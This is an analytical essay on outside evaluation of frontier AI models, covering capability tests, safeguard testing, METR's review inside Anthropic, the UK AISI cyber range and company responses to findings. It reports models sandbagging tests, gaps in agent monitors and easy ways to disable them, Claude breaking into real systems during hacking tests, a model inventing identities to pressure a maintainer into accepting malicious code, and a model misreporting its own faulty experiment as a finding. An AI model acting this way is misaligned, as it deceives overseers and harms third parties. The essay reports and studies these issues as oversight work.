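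The test also has to be no harder than the real step. A model that fails an easier version would almost certainly fail the real step, but one that fails a much harder version may still manage it. If the model passes, the developer can't use the test to rule anything out. Much of the biology evidence in 2025 had this problem. Google's published scores all came from multiple-choice tests, on which Gemini did at least as well as human experts. Multiple-choice questions may be a poor substitute for the bottleneck, but even if they are, they can't show that the model would fail at it.

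Finally, evaluators have to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle when testing for misuse, because evaluators can use versions without safeguards and train them further. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the company lets anyone download it. They can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a government with a large budget and its own specialists. Retests of Meta's cybersecurity benchmark found much that the first attempt had missed.

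Capability tests are less reliable when the danger comes from the model itself. A model that schemes might fail a test on purpose. Evaluators can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of the task done well, but people can't write examples of something they don't know how to do, such as exploiting a kind of software flaw that nobody has discovered. A model acting on its own could also use abilities that its evaluators failed to draw out.

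Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set an upper limit on what a model can do, which is too strong if taken literally, because a bad enough failure is evidence of a limit. If a small model can't follow a simple recipe after specialists have spent weeks trying to help it, it's safe to assume that it can't run a virology laboratory. But this argument is weaker for more capable models, which are the ones developers most need it for. If a model scores near the top of a company's biology tests, the company has to rely on its safeguards or find a harder step that the model still fails.

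Developers sometimes extend the argument to models they haven't built yet. They test for "precursor" skills, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and treat further training as safe until a precursor shows up. This gives a warning only if someone runs the test after the precursor appears and before the dangerous skill does. If the gap is short, the dangerous skill may appear before the next scheduled test. A single improvement, such as a better training method, could also produce both skills at once.

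### Testing with safeguards on and off

A developer can make two different arguments that a model is safe to release. It can argue that the model couldn't do much harm even without safeguards, or that the safeguards will stop it from doing harm. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers to publish evidence on both. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. As the filtered and unfiltered scores in the virology example showed, neither test can stand in for the other. Different results call for different decisions:

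| | The public version refuses dangerous requests | The public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even for download | Perhaps safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Perhaps safe to offer online, if the company guards the model against theft and limits how customers can retrain it | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

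A company that tests a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, can't learn both what the model is able to do and whether the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the main developers' reports and found that OpenAI's o1 system card was the best example of reporting both tests. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but didn't state how often they refused and published no results for the protected versions. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests, so a low score could have reflected refusals rather than a lack of ability.

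Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave test results only for the version with safeguards. At the time, Google also let customers train that version further on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove. The results therefore did not show what the model could do once a customer had removed them.

To show what the second test adds, Bowen and colleagues compared four models from 2024. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated each model's ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone trying to make a chemical weapon might send. A safety filter classified 39 of these requests as unsafe, and they measured how often each model complied with those 39.

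| Model | Correct answers | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

On the knowledge test alone, GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, but GPT-4o complied several times as often. If the highest acceptable score were 60%, OpenAI would have needed better safeguards before offering GPT-4o at all, while o1 might have been safe to offer online. If the limit were 80%, all four models might have been safe to release, but GPT-4o's result would still have been evidence that OpenAI's safeguards might not hold for a more capable successor.

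Both limits are illustrative, and making a weapon takes much more than knowing some chemistry. With 39 requests, GPT-4o's true compliance rate could plausibly be from 35% to 65%, though even 35% is well above the other models' results. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, and may have phrased them in a way that it was unusually likely to comply with. The case is better evidence for running both tests than for any conclusion about these models.

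A developer that has shown its model to be harmless without safeguards could reasonably skip testing them, since they have nothing to prevent. Bowen and colleagues argue that it should still find out whether its safeguards work before it has a model that needs them. This is a good reason to run the test, but not to delay a harmless model because of the result. It is more serious if a developer shows only that its model refuses dangerous requests. It is then relying on nobody finding a new jailbreak or stealing the model, and outsiders can't judge how much harm would follow if someone did.

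Running the test without safeguards is also risky because the developer may have to create an unprotected model that thieves would want. The detailed results may also be too sensitive to publish. Bowen and colleagues suggest giving them to a government institute and telling the public, at a minimum, whether the model crossed each threshold. But readers who learn only that a model stayed below a threshold can't judge that conclusion, much like readers of the o3 report, so the institute's public summary would have to explain the reasoning behind it.

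### Scores near the ceiling

The most common problem with capability tests is that they become too easy. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and acknowledged that the model had reached the limit of what these tests could measure. Even a model that solves all 100 tasks in a test could still fail as many as 3% of similar tasks, because a model with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of solving 100 in a row.

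One way around this is to combine many benchmarks into an index, as Epoch AI does, but the overall score can hide differences between subjects. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall, while Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. For a company choosing a model to write code, the software engineering score would have been more useful than the overall one.

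Few benchmarks report whether a model succeeds every time, as the 45% figure in the code-repair example did. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

To build Humanity's First Exam, researchers at Google wrote starting questions and tried each one four times on five models. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and the mistake looked absurd for such a capable system. The exam has 136 families, each with a starting question and three variations that change details such as the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

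The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a family of question variations only if it answered all of them consistently across repeated tries. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, with 92.4%. The gap was far wider for some smaller models. In a group of twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each solved at least 98.5% of the families at least some of the time, but the least reliable solved only 18.6% consistently.

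Part of the drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions. A model that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of answering four independent questions correctly in a row, and a 54% chance of answering 20 correctly. This is why the result matters for automated work, where a model may take many small steps that nobody checks. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

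Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already gotten wrong, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. The selection probably lowered the newest models' scores less, since the five models used to pick the questions were older ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Google has published about a fifth of the questions and withheld the rest, which should slow contamination.

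### Grading models on an organisation's own work

Even a model that does reliably well on benchmarks may be bad at a job, because most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade easily. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

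The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When Fable was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it had many examples to copy but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

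In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for employees. Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so a customer comparing them there would not have expected that gap. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre.

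A few tasks from one research group can't show how well models would do in a hospital or a law firm, and another organisation's staff might grade more leniently. The scores can also make progress look slower than it is, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that work.

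## What has outside access revealed so far?

Epoch AI could grade released models on its own staff's work, but finding out how quickly a developer is improving its unreleased models requires looking at the company's internal records. METR was able to do this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when it tried to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because if models help build their successors, new ones may arrive faster than anyone can test them.

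### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up from AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

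METR's access had limits. It neither asked to use the unreleased models nor got the chance, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on scores from Anthropic. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

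One of the most useful records showed when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Public launch dates can come months after internal use begins, and they omit models that are never released. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

### From benchmark scores to "twice as fast"

METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The result depended on how METR made the comparison.

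| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

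At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and Brinsa notes that most of the other assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores therefore can't rule out that the pace of progress had hardly increased, or that it had almost tripled. METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgment.

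Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results, like the code repairs described earlier. METR is unsure how far it applies to open-ended work.

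The scores of Anthropic's newer unreleased models make a lasting increase in its pace of progress more plausible. The public models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz calculates that including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published in a system card, to about 1.9. However, Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

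METR found it harder to say how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress had exactly doubled and the causes simply add up, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate and everything else 0.2 times. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the split. One researcher said that people now tried far more ideas because AI could quickly implement ones that used to take a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

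In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all produce nothing useful. Anyone who took 12 times as the speedup in the company's overall progress would have overestimated it about sixfold.

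The visit seems to have changed some minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same thing in public. But outsiders had little reason to trust these statements, since a reputation for rapid progress helps the companies raise money.

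### What readers can check and what they can't

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

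| Question | What METR could publish | What readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Are Anthropic's scores rising faster? | The trend, its uncertainty and the results under other assumptions | That Anthropic scored its unreleased models correctly |
| Is more computing power the reason? | METR's confident answer that it isn't | METR's reading of the company's records |
| Are its training methods improving faster? | That METR saw estimates of this | The estimates |
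| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | A guess of about 80%, with reasons for doubt | Some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations |
| Could something soon slow progress down? | That METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year | The details of possible bottlenecks, and the forecasts |
| How does Anthropic divide its computing power between capabilities and safety? | That Anthropic dropped the check | Anthropic's word, because METR didn't finish checking |

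Readers can therefore judge METR's account of the past year better than its predictions for the next year, but the predictions matter more to anyone deciding whether to regulate.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Another competent team might have interpreted the same evidence differently. This supports Cotra's argument that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions, because a second opinion is most valuable when the evidence is ambiguous.

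Other people can also drop the uncertainty when they repeat the verdict. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in its one-sentence summary that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He repeated the company's argument that the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster. That argument is stronger for estimates of algorithmic progress than for the general nature of a bottleneck, though knowing about a bottleneck could still help a competitor decide where to invest.

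On November 27, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked about the basis for the redactions. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's reply, broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. But Anthropic refuses to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and doesn't offer a confidential briefing instead. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," the company writes, calling this a trade-off that it continues to assess. ISED's guidance would let independent oversight bodies see more than the public does, under controls, but Anthropic has given an elected committee the same access as any other reader. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress use a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents, to get the full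 report.

METR's redaction notices have become more informative over the year. For its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. The companies could redact or anonymize anything non-public about themselves, and METR told readers only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. The report states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing, but METR admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a notice. The November table also covers only important redactions, but it tells readers what kinds of evidence are missing.

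### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic had already addressed the same question in its August 2026 risk report, which has a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News reports repeated this, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

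According to Brinsa, METR read the private version and found it less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

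The public sentence was true if Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 was right, but the estimate was so uncertain that the real figure could easily have been on either side of 2. A reader of the public version would have thought the figure was clearly below 2, and might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5.

Anthropic can defend "not yet" as a fair summary of its view, because it believed the estimate was too high. It also deserves credit for giving METR the private version and letting it publish the comparison. But protecting trade secrets doesn't explain the wording, because saying that the factor might exceed 2 reveals no method, and by November Anthropic was willing to let METR say publicly that progress had roughly doubled.

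The difference also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in November, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to ask whether Anthropic had reached a threshold.

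METR's review appeared 83 days after Benzinga's story. Anthropic published some relevant figures in the meantime, including an estimate in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. But if the pace of progress has doubled, three months now bring as much change as six months used to, so a correction that arrives three months late is less useful than it would have been before.

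### Agreement on the risk, doubts about the evidence

In the same August report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was low. It had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after the company's comments.

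Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and on the training meant to make its models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

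The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because good safeguards might keep the risk low as models improve, whereas a lack of ability protects people only until the next model has it. METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic's models are gaining ability about twice as fast as before, so the main reason for reassurance in July may not last long.

In the review, Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which draws on the public report, roughly half of the text that models process in agent software passes through a monitor that reads both the instructions and the model's output. A further filter picks out about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. Anthropic publicly disclosed that the monitors don't cover all agents and that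 there are simple ways to disable them. Jurkovic and colleagues based their conclusion on the specific weaknesses, which Anthropic described only in the unredacted version.

Anthropic withheld the examples to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is one of the better reasons for secrecy, since a future model that had read how to switch off its monitor might do so. But withholding them still made the company look safer to an informed reader than it was. METR solved this by publishing the conclusion it drew from the examples without the examples, and Anthropic could have done the same in August.

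METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but considered the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of employees that had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

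Readers of the public report could have criticized the survey's size, but they might not have been able to find the miscounted answer, a small error of the kind auditors are meant to catch. Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR published one review of the original and another that accounted for the expected changes. It recommended that readers use the review of the original, which keeps the mistake visible despite the correction.

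The spring review was also partly out of date when it appeared on May 8. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that its conclusions don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model, which the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested in April.

METR agreed in each of these reviews that catastrophic risk was low, but the reviews contain too much criticism for excessive friendliness to be the whole explanation. In each one, METR identified the parts of the argument it found weak, so others can test its criticism. The reviews don't prove that the risk was low, but they do show that the developer's published argument didn't fully support its conclusion. Readers of a system card usually have to find such gaps themselves.

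### An incident that turned up on the way to METR

Preparing to give an outside evaluator access can also uncover problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while preparing material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

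Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company might eventually have discovered the fourth one without METR, but its first search had already finished, and it found the gap because it had to show the records to someone else.

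The incidents also show that outside testers can cause harm. All four occurred in tests built for Anthropic by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The UK institute also had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Evaluators who switch off a model's safeguards need security as good as the developer's.

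### The UK institute's hacking test

METR needed Anthropic's approval for what it published about the company's private data. A government body is in a stronger position when it runs its own test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 1, 2026, reports how three OpenAI models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without affecting real computers.

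AISI built a series of such ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier one, a small company network with weak defenses. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

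Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but luck can't explain the gap between the Astra models and Sol. The conditions also favored the attacker. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. So the result shows what models can do without safeguards against a hardened but unattended network.

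An outsider couldn't repeat the test. AISI has published a paper about it, but repeating it would require a working copy of the network and versions of the models without cyber safeguards, and the public can't get either. AISI has a good reason not to release the network, because releasing it could contaminate its planned tests of other companies' models. Another government institute could repeat the test if AISI shared the network and OpenAI agreed to provide the models.

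Readers therefore have to trust AISI, though they have more reason to trust it than a developer reporting its own score. AISI doesn't sell the models, and it disclosed the setup error that made its result less impressive. Its finding also supports the "critical" cybersecurity rating that OpenAI gave Astra in September. The result was useful even though nobody could rerun it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess now how well they could withstand an attack.

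### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An evaluator can discover a serious problem and publish it without making anyone safer, if the developer doesn't fix it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence of what companies had done. Casper's team collected 449 reports on advanced models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed these down:

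1. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings.
2. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer, and concerned a hazard that might be credible by the standards of developers' own safety policies.
3. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.
4. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

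The study counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Under this strict test, if an evaluator reported a jailbreak and the company blocked it without saying why, the study would record no response, even though the evaluation had worked as intended. A company may also keep a fix quiet to avoid drawing attention to a weakness that other models share.

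Outsiders can't tell whether companies ignored the 86% of findings that have no recorded response. Companies must have responded to some of them, but nobody knows how many, and a company that had fixed a dangerous fault would often have good reason to say so. Policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in just one case.

The team compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A case at OpenAI shows what is missing at present. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several, and OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the system in use. METR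 has not verified the repairs, though in an industry with formal follow-up someone would have to.
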